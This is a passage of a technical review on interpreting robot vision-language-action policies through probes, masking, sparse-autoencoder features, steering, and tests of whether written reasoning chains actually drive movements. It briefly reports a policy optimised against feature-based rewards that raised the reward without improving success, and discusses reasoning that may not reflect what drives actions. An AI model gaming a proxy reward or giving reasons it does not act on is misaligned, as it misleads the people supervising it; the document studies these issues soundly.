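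### Information that a weighted sum can recover

A linear probe predicts some fact from the activations of one layer. With $\mathbf{h}$ for the activations, it computes

$$\hat{y}=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+b.$$

The engineer fits $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ on recordings with known answers, such as whether the gripper was holding the bowl. Probes are deliberately simple because a weighted sum can only pick up what the activations already contain in a fairly direct form. A more powerful model might instead compute the answer from the image information in $\mathbf{h}$.

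By this test, VLAs hold a lot of information. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier probes that recovered object positions and actions from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues trained probes on $\pi_{0.5}$ while it controlled a real arm in two tasks, putting a pot and its lid on a stove and stacking cups. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random moment when a given fact is true above a random moment when that fact is false, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the vision-language part, the median scores for the two tasks were 0.998 and 0.992. Probes there also predicted the next action before the action expert had run, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00.

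Ahmed and colleagues then repeated the stove test on a copy of $\pi_{0.5}$ with untrained weights. The score fell to 0.51 in the action expert. It was still 0.87 in the vision-language part, because the images and joint readings enter there and even random weights pass much of that information along. A network that has learned nothing can therefore score well, so only the improvement over an untrained copy is evidence of what training added.

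Probes can also help locate information within the network. Grant and colleagues identified the robot's goal with 76.4% accuracy from the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$ and 62.6% from its action expert. In SmolVLA, they recovered the physical state of the scene far better from the action expert than from the vision-language part. Both results fit their view that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert works out the movement, although the difference in goal accuracy is modest.

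A probe that recovers the bowl's true position still leaves open whether the movement depended on it.

### Parts of the image that change the movement

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, test which parts of the camera image a robot's action depends on. They mask regions of the image, run the policy on the results, and measure how much its predicted action changes. They use these changes to estimate an Interventional Significance Score for each region and display the scores as a heat map. Engineers often use attention maps for the same purpose, but these show where the network takes in information, which may not affect the action.

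A second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, is the share of the heat map's highest-scoring tenth that falls on irrelevant parts of the image. The researchers mark which parts are irrelevant and which show the arm and the objects in the task. The ratio averaged 0.17 in one demonstration run.

When a policy failed to stack cups, its actions depended on the background, textures and shadows, whereas in successful attempts they depended on the arm, the gripper and the cups. Zhang and colleagues found that policies that relied more on irrelevant details succeeded less often in new environments, and the project page reports a correlation of −0.77 between their attribution measure and task success. That correlation is strong enough to help an engineer choose between policies before deployment, but it does not establish that reliance on shadows caused the failures, since limited training data could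 produce both the reliance and the failures.

Masking can also mislead, because a policy may react to the mask itself as a strange object. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy still produced correct actions at the masking level they chose. They also disturbed the irrelevant regions in three other ways, and the resulting changes in action correlated with their scores at 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72. This comparison could have refuted the heat maps, but it supported them. The maps show where in the image the policy's evidence lies, but not what the policy inferred from it.

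### Splitting activations into features

Engineers need to interpret the activations themselves to learn what the policy inferred. A single coordinate rarely means anything on its own because it mixes parts of many quantities. This mixing, called superposition, occurs because a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a dictionary of $m$ directions $\mathbf{u}_i$, usually more than the layer has coordinates, and rebuilds each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from a few of them. With scaling factors folded into the weights, Ahmed and colleagues' version is

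$$\alpha_i(\mathbf{x})=\max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b_i),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{c}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

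The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises active features. Swann et al. and Grant et al. use a variant that drops the second term and keeps only the 64 or 100 strongest features at each step.

Suppose a layer had only two coordinates and the dictionary three directions:

- $\mathbf{u}_1=(1,\,0)$, "gripper near bowl"
- $\mathbf{u}_2=(0,\,1)$, "bowl grasped"
- $\mathbf{u}_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$, "gripper about to close"

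With $\mathbf{c}=0$, the activation $(1.4,\,0.8)$ has two exact decompositions:

$$(1.4,\,0.8)=0.8\,\mathbf{u}_1+1.0\,\mathbf{u}_3=1.4\,\mathbf{u}_1+0.8\,\mathbf{u}_2.$$

On the first reading, the gripper is near the bowl and about to close, and on the second, it has already grasped the bowl. The penalty is $1.8\lambda$ for the first and $2.2\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first. This choice depends on the assumption that a network uses few features at a time, not on anything in the activation itself, so researchers need further tests before they trust a reading.

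Real dictionaries are much larger. Ahmed and colleagues split a 4,096-coordinate layer of OpenVLA into 16,384 features, of which roughly 40 to 50 are active for a given token. The features left 19.5% of the variation in the activations unexplained in the spatial suite, and 22.3% when the objects started in unfamiliar positions. Two autoencoders trained from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features, so the rest depend partly on chance.

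### Are most features memorised?

Training an autoencoder requires no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Swann and colleagues did this by looking at the recordings in which each feature was most active. They examined 120 randomly chosen features from $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA and judged 95 interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity matched a recognisable event or visual state.

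A feature can be interpretable and still be of little use. If it is active only in recordings of one chessboard in one office, an engineer can describe it easily but learns nothing about how the robot grasps things elsewhere. Swann and colleagues call such features memorised, and call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many recordings. They labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula to sort the rest:

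$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1 o+\beta_2 c+\beta_3 a+\beta_4 r).$$

Here $o$ is how often the feature switches on in a recording where it is active at all, $c$ is the share of recordings in which it is active, $a$ is its average peak strength, $r$ is the fraction of a recording that a typical active stretch covers, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The table shows the results for OpenVLA and for the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$. DROID is a large collection of demonstrations on real robot arms in many places.

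| Policy | Recordings | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | DROID, 1,545 tasks | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | LIBERO, 40 tasks | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO goals suite, 10 tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

The low shares agree with the behaviour of policies that miss an object after someone moves it, and the order of the rows suggests that varied training produces more general features. But the formula undercounts them, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. One feature is active at the start of 73% of LIBERO recordings, whatever the task, apparently because the arm is in its home position. For this feature the LIBERO formula gives

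$$\sigma(-4.20+1.89\cdot 1+1.80\cdot 0.732+0.52\cdot 0.037-0.36\cdot 0.127)\approx 0.27,$$

and so classes it as memorised. Even a feature that switched on exactly once in every LIBERO recording would score below one half, unless its peak was exceptionally strong.

Swann and colleagues fitted a separate formula for DROID, because a feature's presence in many recordings is stronger evidence that it is general when the recordings are varied. The DROID formula would give the home-position feature's four numbers a probability of 0.64 and class the feature as general. Part of the gap between 2.6% and 10.8% may therefore come from the difference between the formulas. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also uses these measures, combining them with three others to compare features across different kinds of robot policy.

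Ahmed and colleagues object to two other choices that Swann and colleagues made. The first was to average the activations of all tokens at each moment into one vector before training the autoencoder. Swann and colleagues did this because they regard the moment as the natural unit for a robot, and because storing every token for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. The second was to name features by inspection, without testing each name on recordings that weren't used to choose it.

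Ahmed and colleagues instead train the autoencoder on each token separately, so that an image patch, a word and a planned movement stay apart. Before looking at any feature, they fix a list of concepts, which covers states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". If $F$ is the set of moments when a feature is active above some threshold and $X$ the set of moments when a concept is true, they calculate

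$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap X|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap X|}{|X|}.$$

A feature can be named after a concept only if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. The name must then meet the same standards on at least five held-out recordings, with no single recording supplying more than half the cases.

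Suppose a feature is active at 200 moments, 190 of them just before the gripper closes. Its precision is 0.95. If the gripper closes 1,000 times in all, its recall is 0.19, because the feature is inactive before 81% of closures. An engineer can still label the feature "gripper closing next" and rely on it when it is active, but should infer little from any one feature being inactive.

In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 decision features per suite and 13 to 28 state features kept their names when objects started in unfamiliar positions, and some also kept them on a task absent from the autoencoder's training data. Under the same rule, no individual neurons, random directions or features of an untrained copy received names. On the real arm, features of $\pi_{0.5}$ kept their names for 14 concepts in the stove task and 6 in the cup task.

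This shows that general features exist in a policy where Swann and colleagues found very few, but not that most features are general. At most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features (under 0.4%) kept a name in any suite, though this count leaves out general features for anything not on the list of concepts. Ahmed and colleagues also changed the averaging, the dictionary size and the naming method together, and none of their ablations restores the averaging alone. In a small trial, Swann and colleagues kept the word tokens separate but still averaged each camera's image. The features were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer looked general. The team suspects that it had too little data.

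Separate evidence that averaging can discard something important comes from Grant and colleagues. They replaced a policy's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot carry on. With an autoencoder that averaged over the 50 positions of the action chunk, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the activations. Averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The effect depends on the policy:

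| Policy | Success, tokens kept separate | Success, tokens averaged |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

The loss also depends on how the researchers write the reconstruction back. On OpenVLA-OFT, the loss disappeared when they added the reconstruction to the original activations as a correction instead of replacing them.

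Grant and colleagues' result doesn't overturn the counts in Swann and colleagues' table, because Grant and colleagues averaged over planned movements, while the counts come from averages over images and words. But it does show that a reconstruction can look accurate and still lack what the robot needs. The same happened with the original OpenVLA without any averaging. Its autoencoders explained 87% to 96% of the variation, yet inserting them at any layer but the last reduced success to zero. OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 discrete values, and small errors were enough to change the choice.

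### Steering the arm

A name that passes every test on recordings still only says when a feature is active. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to test whether changing such internal units changes what a VLA does. They worked without an autoencoder, because robot data is scarce. In each layer of the network, a feed-forward block computes

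$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i,$$

where $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron contributes. These vectors have the same format as the network's final output, so the researchers could work out which words each one makes more likely. They grouped neurons whose words had to do with "fast", "slow" or "up", and then held the activations of a whole group at a fixed value while the robot moved.

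In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, using groups of 10 or 20 neurons. The gripper travelled on average 27.73% further with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, but the size of the effect varied widely between settings. The "up" neurons had almost no effect in the early layers and much more in the late ones. For a real UR5 arm, they fine-tuned $\pi_0$-FAST, a variant of $\pi_0$ that outputs movements as tokens, on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, with varying lift heights, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate, at varying speeds. No instruction mentioned height or speed. According to Grant and colleagues' summary of the results, steering changed both. So a network trained only to output movements still connects the concept "slow" to moving slowly.

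An engineer can also steer the model along a probe's direction. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues use linear probes to read a quantity and then make the smallest change to the activations that moves it to the desired value. Grant and colleagues report that, on a real arm, this changed how $\pi_{0.5}$ grasped and which object it chose.

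Engineers can use autoencoder features to steer stages of a task. Swann and colleagues picked a feature of $\pi_{0.5}$ that is active when the gripper is above its target, and added its direction to the activations throughout a run. In three LIBERO tasks, the arm went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Steering with a feature for carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one task it pushed the basket aside. Swann and colleagues demonstrated this on a few tasks and gave no success counts. They add that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect when steered.

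*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) links features to events in the task and then suppresses them. Grant and colleagues report that this lowered the success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. A fall in success is weaker evidence than a predicted movement, because it may only mean that the intervention broke the policy. In Grant and colleagues' own tests on $\pi_{0.5}$, suppressing a feature cut the success rate by half or more in at least 40% of the combinations of feature and task at most depths of the action expert. In other policies, suppression often had no effect. The share of combinations of concept and task that showed no change ranged from 28% in SmolVLA to 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues suggest that several features carry the same concept. If so, a feature can be part of the mechanism even though removing it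 changes nothing.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether raising a feature makes the arm move in the way the feature is named for. They held the feature at 1.5 times the highest value it reached in training, at every step of a run, and counted the steps on which the arm made the predicted movement. They ran fourteen tests on OpenVLA in simulation, covering seven movements across three LIBERO suites, on tasks that the autoencoder had not seen. In twelve of them, the share of steps with the predicted movement rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. For instance, the feature for moving up in the objects suite raised the share from 0.14 to 1.00 and, after twenty steps, left the arm 22 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been. In these twelve tests, random directions and other features raised the share by at most 0.08. In the other two tests, both for moving down, the share rose less,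 from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54.

The same test on $\pi_{0.5}$ moved the arm the wrong way. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature named for movement along the positive x-axis, the share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06. They then calculated which change in the activations would push the movement most strongly in that direction. They checked nine named features, covering several movements, and all nine pointed slightly against the change calculated for their movement. Linear probes trained on labelled data did too. When they clamped a feature that pointed the same way as the calculated change, the share rose to 1.00. That feature's activity was associated with the opposite movement, but too weakly for the feature to be given a name.

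Ahmed and colleagues argue that the names are still correct and that the reversal lies in how $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions. That defence is fair for reading a recording, since the feature does reliably accompany the movement. But an engineer who used the name to correct the robot would push it the wrong way. The direction that best predicts a movement can differ from the one that produces it, and the probes had not revealed this.

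Features associated with success do not necessarily produce it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes using autoencoder features as a reward for Octo, an open robot policy, in simulation. Choosing action chunks by their features greatly increased the reward but did not improve the robot's success.

Ahmed and colleagues steered features for arm movements, but not state features such as "gripper near bowl", and they have not yet steered a real robot. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while "gripper near bowl" is inactive, the pattern suggests that the gripper is closing too early. But nobody has yet shown that activating "gripper near bowl" would change when the gripper closes.

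### Who can use these methods

All of these methods except image masking require the policy's weights, or at least access to its activations, so the published work covers open models such as OpenVLA, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T. An engineer whose company runs a closed model through a supplier's interface could still mask parts of the image and watch how the output changes, but could not train a probe or steer a feature.

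The work also takes many runs and a lot of computing. Grant and colleagues used more than 420,000 rollouts, over 520 autoencoders and about 10,000 hours on data-centre graphics processors to study six policies. Studying one policy takes much less, but Ahmed and colleagues still trained each OpenVLA autoencoder on three to four million activation vectors. They also needed to know which concepts were true at every moment. A simulator supplies this automatically, but on the real arm they had to derive it from joint positions, hand sensors and outlines of the objects in the camera images.

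Engineers have to repeat some of the work for each robot, because fine-tuning on new hardware changes the internal representations, as Grant and colleagues point out. A developer who updates the policy would have to recheck the names before relying on them.

An engineer can get some use from features without running the robot. Swann and colleagues compared versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ saved at different points in fine-tuning and found that the model's features became active in fewer of the recordings as training went on. The trend reversed under a training method that keeps the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language part. The differences were small, and they call the evidence weak, but a developer could use such a measure to decide which versions to put through expensive tests on real hardware.

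A floor operator can't do any of this in the half second before the next action chunk. But reading features that engineers have already named is much faster than finding them, and Ahmed and colleagues use theirs to trigger a failure alarm while the robot runs.

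## Does the robot's written reasoning drive its movements?

Some VLAs generate text about the scene and their next step before they move. Engineers call this text a reasoning chain, and a supervisor can read it without access to the network's activations. The chain explains a movement only if the movement depends on it, and Guo and colleagues warn that a readable chain does not guarantee this.

### From instruction to chain to movement

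In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write a chain of reasoning before it moves. Each time, the model rephrases the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask, states a direction such as "move left", and gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image. On a real arm, it succeeded in 66% of trials from a familiar camera view and 64% from an unfamiliar one. OpenVLA trained on the same robot data without the chain succeeded in 44% and 30%.

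Zawalski and colleagues used other models to produce these chains after people had demonstrated the tasks. Software located the objects and worked out the direction of each movement from the arm's recorded motion, and a language model then wrote the plan and a short reason for each movement. The policy therefore learned from reasons that a language model had supplied for movements a human operator had already made. This teaches the policy to write plausible reasons, but not necessarily to act on them.

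The chains can still seem to explain the robot's mistakes. When someone asked for a screwdriver, the arm reached for a hammer, and the chain showed that the policy had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that reading chains is not a "bullet-proof" method, because the model could write one plan and follow another, though they found that chains and movements often correlated strongly. That correlation does not show that the chains drive the movements, because the wrong label and the wrong reach could both have come from the same misreading of the image.

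Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe a later policy of this kind. With $V$ for the images, $L$ for the instruction, $R$ for the chain and $A$ for the movements, it computes

$$P(A,R\mid V,L)=P(A\mid V,L,R)\,P(R\mid V,L).$$

The network writes the chain word by word, then outputs a chunk of ten movements all at once, and starts again with new images. The movements depend on the images, the instruction and the chain, written as $P(A\mid V,L,R)$. Unlike in $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction therefore has a direct route to the movements. The images have one too, so the chain could be entirely accurate and still have no effect on what the robot does.

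Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents a VLA that alternates between written thoughts and movements and can control several robots, including a humanoid. While the humanoid packed a bag, the model wrote that its next step was to pick up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and described how the arms and wrists would move. When a water bottle slipped from the right hand and landed near the left, the next thought was to pick it up with the left hand. Turning on the thinking noticeably improved progress on multi-step tasks.

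Parada (2025) announced the model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* and wrote that its ability to explain its thinking makes its decisions "more transparent". Google DeepMind cites "qualitative evidence" for this benefit, namely that people can inspect the thoughts and predict the robot's next steps. Such predictions are useful to an operator who has to stay clear of the robot's arm. But a thought can predict a movement without causing it, as the screwdriver label might have done.

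### Helpful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a car changes lanes and writes that a fallen tree is blocking its lane. If the reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is absent.

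Their strictest definition allows the camera image to influence the movement only through the text. With $o$ for the image and other observations, $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the reasoning steps and $a$ for the movement, the policy must satisfy

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=p(z_1\mid o)\left[\prod_{k=2}^{K}p(z_k\mid z_{k-1})\right]p(a\mid z_K).$$

If someone changed the last step from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right. A robot arm could hardly meet this standard, because "move down to the bowl" does not give the bowl's exact position, so the network must also use the image to guide the gripper. For arms, it is more useful to ask which aspects of a movement the chain determines.

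DeepThinkVLA shows that written reasoning can improve a robot's performance without directly causing its movements. Yin and colleagues trained the model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded completed tasks. It succeeded in 97.0% of runs on the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 93.8% for the same design trained without written reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with placeholders at run time, the model still succeeded in 96.5% of runs, keeping 2.7 of the 3.2 points gained. Learning to write about the scene may have improved the internal states from which the network computes its movements.

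Replacing the chain with random text did much more harm. In the version trained only by imitation, average success fell from 96.8% to 85.1%, and success in the goals suite fell to 60.2%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the policy uses the chain when it is coherent and relies on the images otherwise. A simpler explanation is that random text, like an empty instruction, can disrupt the network just because it is unusual.

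Yin and colleagues then restricted the arm's joints, so that the same plan required different movements. The version trained only by imitation lost 32.0 percentage points, about the same as $\pi_0$-FAST, which writes no chain and lost 31.6. They call the imitated chains "fake reasoning". After reinforcement learning, the loss was 24.4 points. Hiding the chain increased it to 27.7, which they take as evidence that the training had connected the chain to the movements. But hiding the chain also increased the imitation-only version's loss, from 32.0 to 35.9 points, so by that measure the "fake" reasoning contributed at least as much. Reinforcement learning made the robot more robust, but these figures are weak evidence that it did so through the chain.

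### The right reasoning for the wrong instruction

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, created a conflict between DeepThinkVLA's instruction and its reasoning chain by changing the object named in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the policy wrote its own chain as usual, from the wrong instruction. In another, it received the chain that it writes when it sees the same image with the correct instruction, refreshed before every chunk of movements. The policy still received the wrong instruction directly when generating those movements. Success always meant completing the original task.

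| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Each row covers 600 simulated runs, 60 for each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's goals suite. The last two rows use the same wrong instructions, scenes and starting positions, and only the chain differs. Replacing the misleading chain with a correct one raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks, so the movements depend on the chain's content. However, this increase combines the effects of removing a misleading chain and supplying a correct one. Trinh and colleagues suggest separating these effects by pairing the wrong instruction with an empty chain.

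The correct chain recovered 56% of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction, which left success 38.0 points below normal. Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points, because they expected the chain to determine almost entirely which object the robot acts on. The chain's effect was large, but smaller than they had predicted.

The remaining 38.0 points do not measure the instruction's influence either. Some of the gap may come from giving the policy two conflicting texts, which it would not normally encounter. The experimental method may also contribute, since supplying a chain differs slightly from letting the policy write one. Trinh and colleagues checked this at a single moment by giving the policy its own chain back. The first movement changed by up to about a quarter of its largest displacement, but they did not measure the effect on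 whole runs.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. For turning on the stove, the correct chain raised success from 3.3% to 90.0%. For putting the wine bottle on the rack, it raised success from zero to only 10.0%, although the policy normally succeeds in 91.7% of runs. A supervisor would have good reason to treat the chain as a cause of the movement in the first task, but much less reason in the second, even if the two chains read equally well.

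Trinh and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks where only language sets the goal, as in the goals suite. In LIBERO's other suites, a policy can infer more of the task from the image. Every task in the spatial suite is to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, so the instruction is needed only to identify the bowl. Each scene in the objects suite is used for only one task, as are eight of the nine scenes in the suite of longer tasks. A policy that has learned these scenes may move correctly regardless of what the chain contains, as Grant and colleagues' tests with empty instructions also suggest.

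Models also differ in how closely they follow the instruction and the reasoning chain. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another policy, GraspVLA, in which the chain and the instruction were for different tasks. GraspVLA completed the chain's task in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instruction's task.

Their main result is compatible with the small effect of hiding DeepThinkVLA's chain. A correct instruction already names the goal, so the policy can work without the chain, but the chain can redirect the arm when the instruction is wrong. In an ordinary run, the instruction and the chain name the same object, so an observer cannot tell which one the movement followed.

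### Better movements without better reasoning, and the reverse

Evidence from driving suggests a looser connection. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a reasoning chain and then output a path for the car. Foutter and colleagues compared a version trained by imitation with one that had also gone through reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator looked at the camera image and both chains, and judged whether the chains differed substantially and whether each one matched the scene. The researchers measured how close each predicted path came to the human driver's path by the average displacement error,

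$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t-a_t^{\star}\rVert_2,$$

where $a_t$ is a predicted position and $a_t^{\star}$ the recorded one. They looked at sideways and forward errors separately.

After reinforcement learning, the vehicle's sideways errors fell most reliably when its written reasoning had also improved. But they also fell when the reasoning from before and after training was of similar quality and neither version matched the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier version. When the two versions were similar, forward errors fell by similar amounts whether or not the reasoning matched the scene. A developer therefore cannot infer from better driving that the written reasons have become more accurate.

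This result does not show that the chains have no effect on the models' paths, because Foutter and colleagues did not alter any chain in this comparison. The part of the model that outputs the path may have learned to do better with the same text. The sample is also small once divided into these categories. Foutter and colleagues called the link between reasoning and performance "inconclusive", and then trained a critic, Pinocchio, that rewards more consistent reasoning.

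Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, altered the chains of reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but its chain gave the green light for traffic going straight as a reason to accelerate. When they substituted a chain that included the arrow and a decision to stop, the predicted path slowed towards a stop. The error of the best of six predicted paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. The text clearly affected the driving in this scene. Improving the model's reasoning also reduced collisions in simulated drives that it had handled badly.

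The same approach did little for DeepThinkVLA. In one run, the policy wrote that it was holding a box of cream cheese when it was not, and correcting the statement barely changed its next movements. Karnik and colleagues then used a second model to steer the policy's reasoning as it was being written. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper held something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%, as judged by another AI model. Yet task success over 1,509 runs on LIBERO-Plus hardly changed.

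This seems to contradict the 47.8-point recovery, which came from a policy of the same design. The results probably differ because the two teams changed different parts of the chain. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the chain named, in a scene that did not indicate the goal. Karnik and colleagues corrected claims about the current state of the scene, much of which the policy can get from its images. Most of their tasks also came from suites where the image helps to identify the goal. If this is right, the chain helps to select the goal, while the images largely determine when the robot grasps and releases objects.

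For the gripper that closes short of the bowl, the two kinds of statement would then deserve different amounts of trust. "Pick up the bowl" could explain fairly well why the arm went there, but "The fingers are around the rim" could be a poor account of why the gripper closed, even though a safety engineer would most want to rely on that second statement.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, test how much a movement depends on the chain without writing a different chain. They make the policy act after only the first $i$ of its $N$ reasoning steps, and compare the resulting movement $A_i$ with the movement $A$ that follows the complete chain:

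$$AF_i=\lVert A_i-A\rVert_1.$$

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two movements. If the complete chain leads to a movement of 3 centimetres left and 1 centimetre down, and the plan alone leads to 1 centimetre left and 1 centimetre down, the score is 2. Duan and colleagues interpret a higher score as a sign that the movement depends more on the missing steps, and so that the chain is more faithful.

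This measure records how much the movement changed, but not whether it changed in the way we would predict from the missing text. A truncated chain might also disturb the arm merely because it is unusual. A low score could mean either that the policy ignores the later steps or that the earlier steps already determine the movement.

One of Duan and colleagues' own results shows the problem. The score was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning, although a policy that relied on its chain of reasoning should differ most from its usual behaviour in that case. They suggest this is because they started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. The policy may have kept that ability, so an incomplete chain disturbs it more than a missing one. DeepThinkVLA behaved similarly when its chain was random or hidden.

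Fast ECoT mainly aims to speed up the original method, which took about five seconds per movement on a consumer graphics card. Duan and colleagues cut this to about 0.7 seconds by reusing earlier text and updating the chain in the background while the robot moves. Average success on LIBERO rose from 70.3% to 77.5%, but the faithfulness score generally fell, probably because the text lagged further behind the movements. A supervisor reading the chain on a screen may therefore see text based on an earlier image.

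### Correcting the robot in words

If the text affects the movement, a person should be able to correct the robot by editing the text. Zawalski and colleagues tried this on their hardest tasks, where their policy succeeded in 32% of trials. An operator could interrupt each trial once and say something like "the screwdriver is in the back right corner" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the policy's written reasoning to match, and the policy kept the new reasoning for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%. OpenVLA and the much larger RT-2-X, which don't write out their reasoning, improved less when ChatGPT added the same kind of feedback to their instructions.

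This is good evidence from a real robot arm that rewriting the chain can change what the robot does. It is weaker evidence about the chains the policy writes for itself, because the operator added facts and a sense of timing that the policy lacked. A trial in which someone interrupted the robot and reworded its chain without adding information would show how much the interruption alone contributed. Someone else could also corrupt any chain that a supervisor can correct.

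Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, asked which failures a person can correct. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ on 90 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions. When a policy failed on an instruction, an annotator assigned that instruction to one of four kinds.

| Failure | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
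| Picks the wrong object, though the instruction names it directly | 25% | 22% |
| Reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
| Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

Their correction bypasses the policy's reasoning. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts it into a direction, a size and a time window, and software adds the resulting offset $\delta_t$ to the policy's own movement:

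$$a_t^{\text{corr}}=a_t+\delta_t.$$

After that window, the policy continues alone. An offset can change only the size and direction of a movement, so Kwon and colleagues expected it to help only with misjudged movements. They wrote corrections for tasks with such errors and replayed them on failed runs. This recovered 65 of all 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of all 328 on unfamiliar ones.

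They also moved the base of a real arm, which made $\pi_{0.5}$ miss its grasps. A one-sentence correction for each failing set of trials raised success from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30 in two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 in 30 to 24 in 30 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with or without a correction, because the policy could not complete the sequence of steps.

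The simulation figures are less reliable. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves and did not test how many failures a second attempt without a correction would have recovered. They also applied the corrections only after failures. When they instead applied one to all 50 runs of a microwave task, it recovered 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures. The real-arm results avoid this last problem because the correction was applied to every trial.

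Rewriting the chain can redirect the robot to a different object, but an offset cannot specify "the other bowl". More than 70% of the failing instructions involved a wrong target or plan, so a supervisor has to know what kind of failure occurred before choosing a correction. Even a correction that works may leave the cause unknown. If the gripper closes short of the bowl, "forward a little" could correct the grasp without showing the engineer which fault caused the miss.

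## Can the written reasoning be made more truthful?

Editing a policy's reasoning chain can change what the robot does, but the chain that the policy generates may still describe the robot's movement poorly. Developers can try to improve the chains in training by rewarding those that match the scene and the movement. They can also leave the policy unchanged and have software check each movement against the written plan before the robot carries it out. However, generating text takes time, which gives developers a reason to drop the written reasoning.

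### What a truthful chain would have to do

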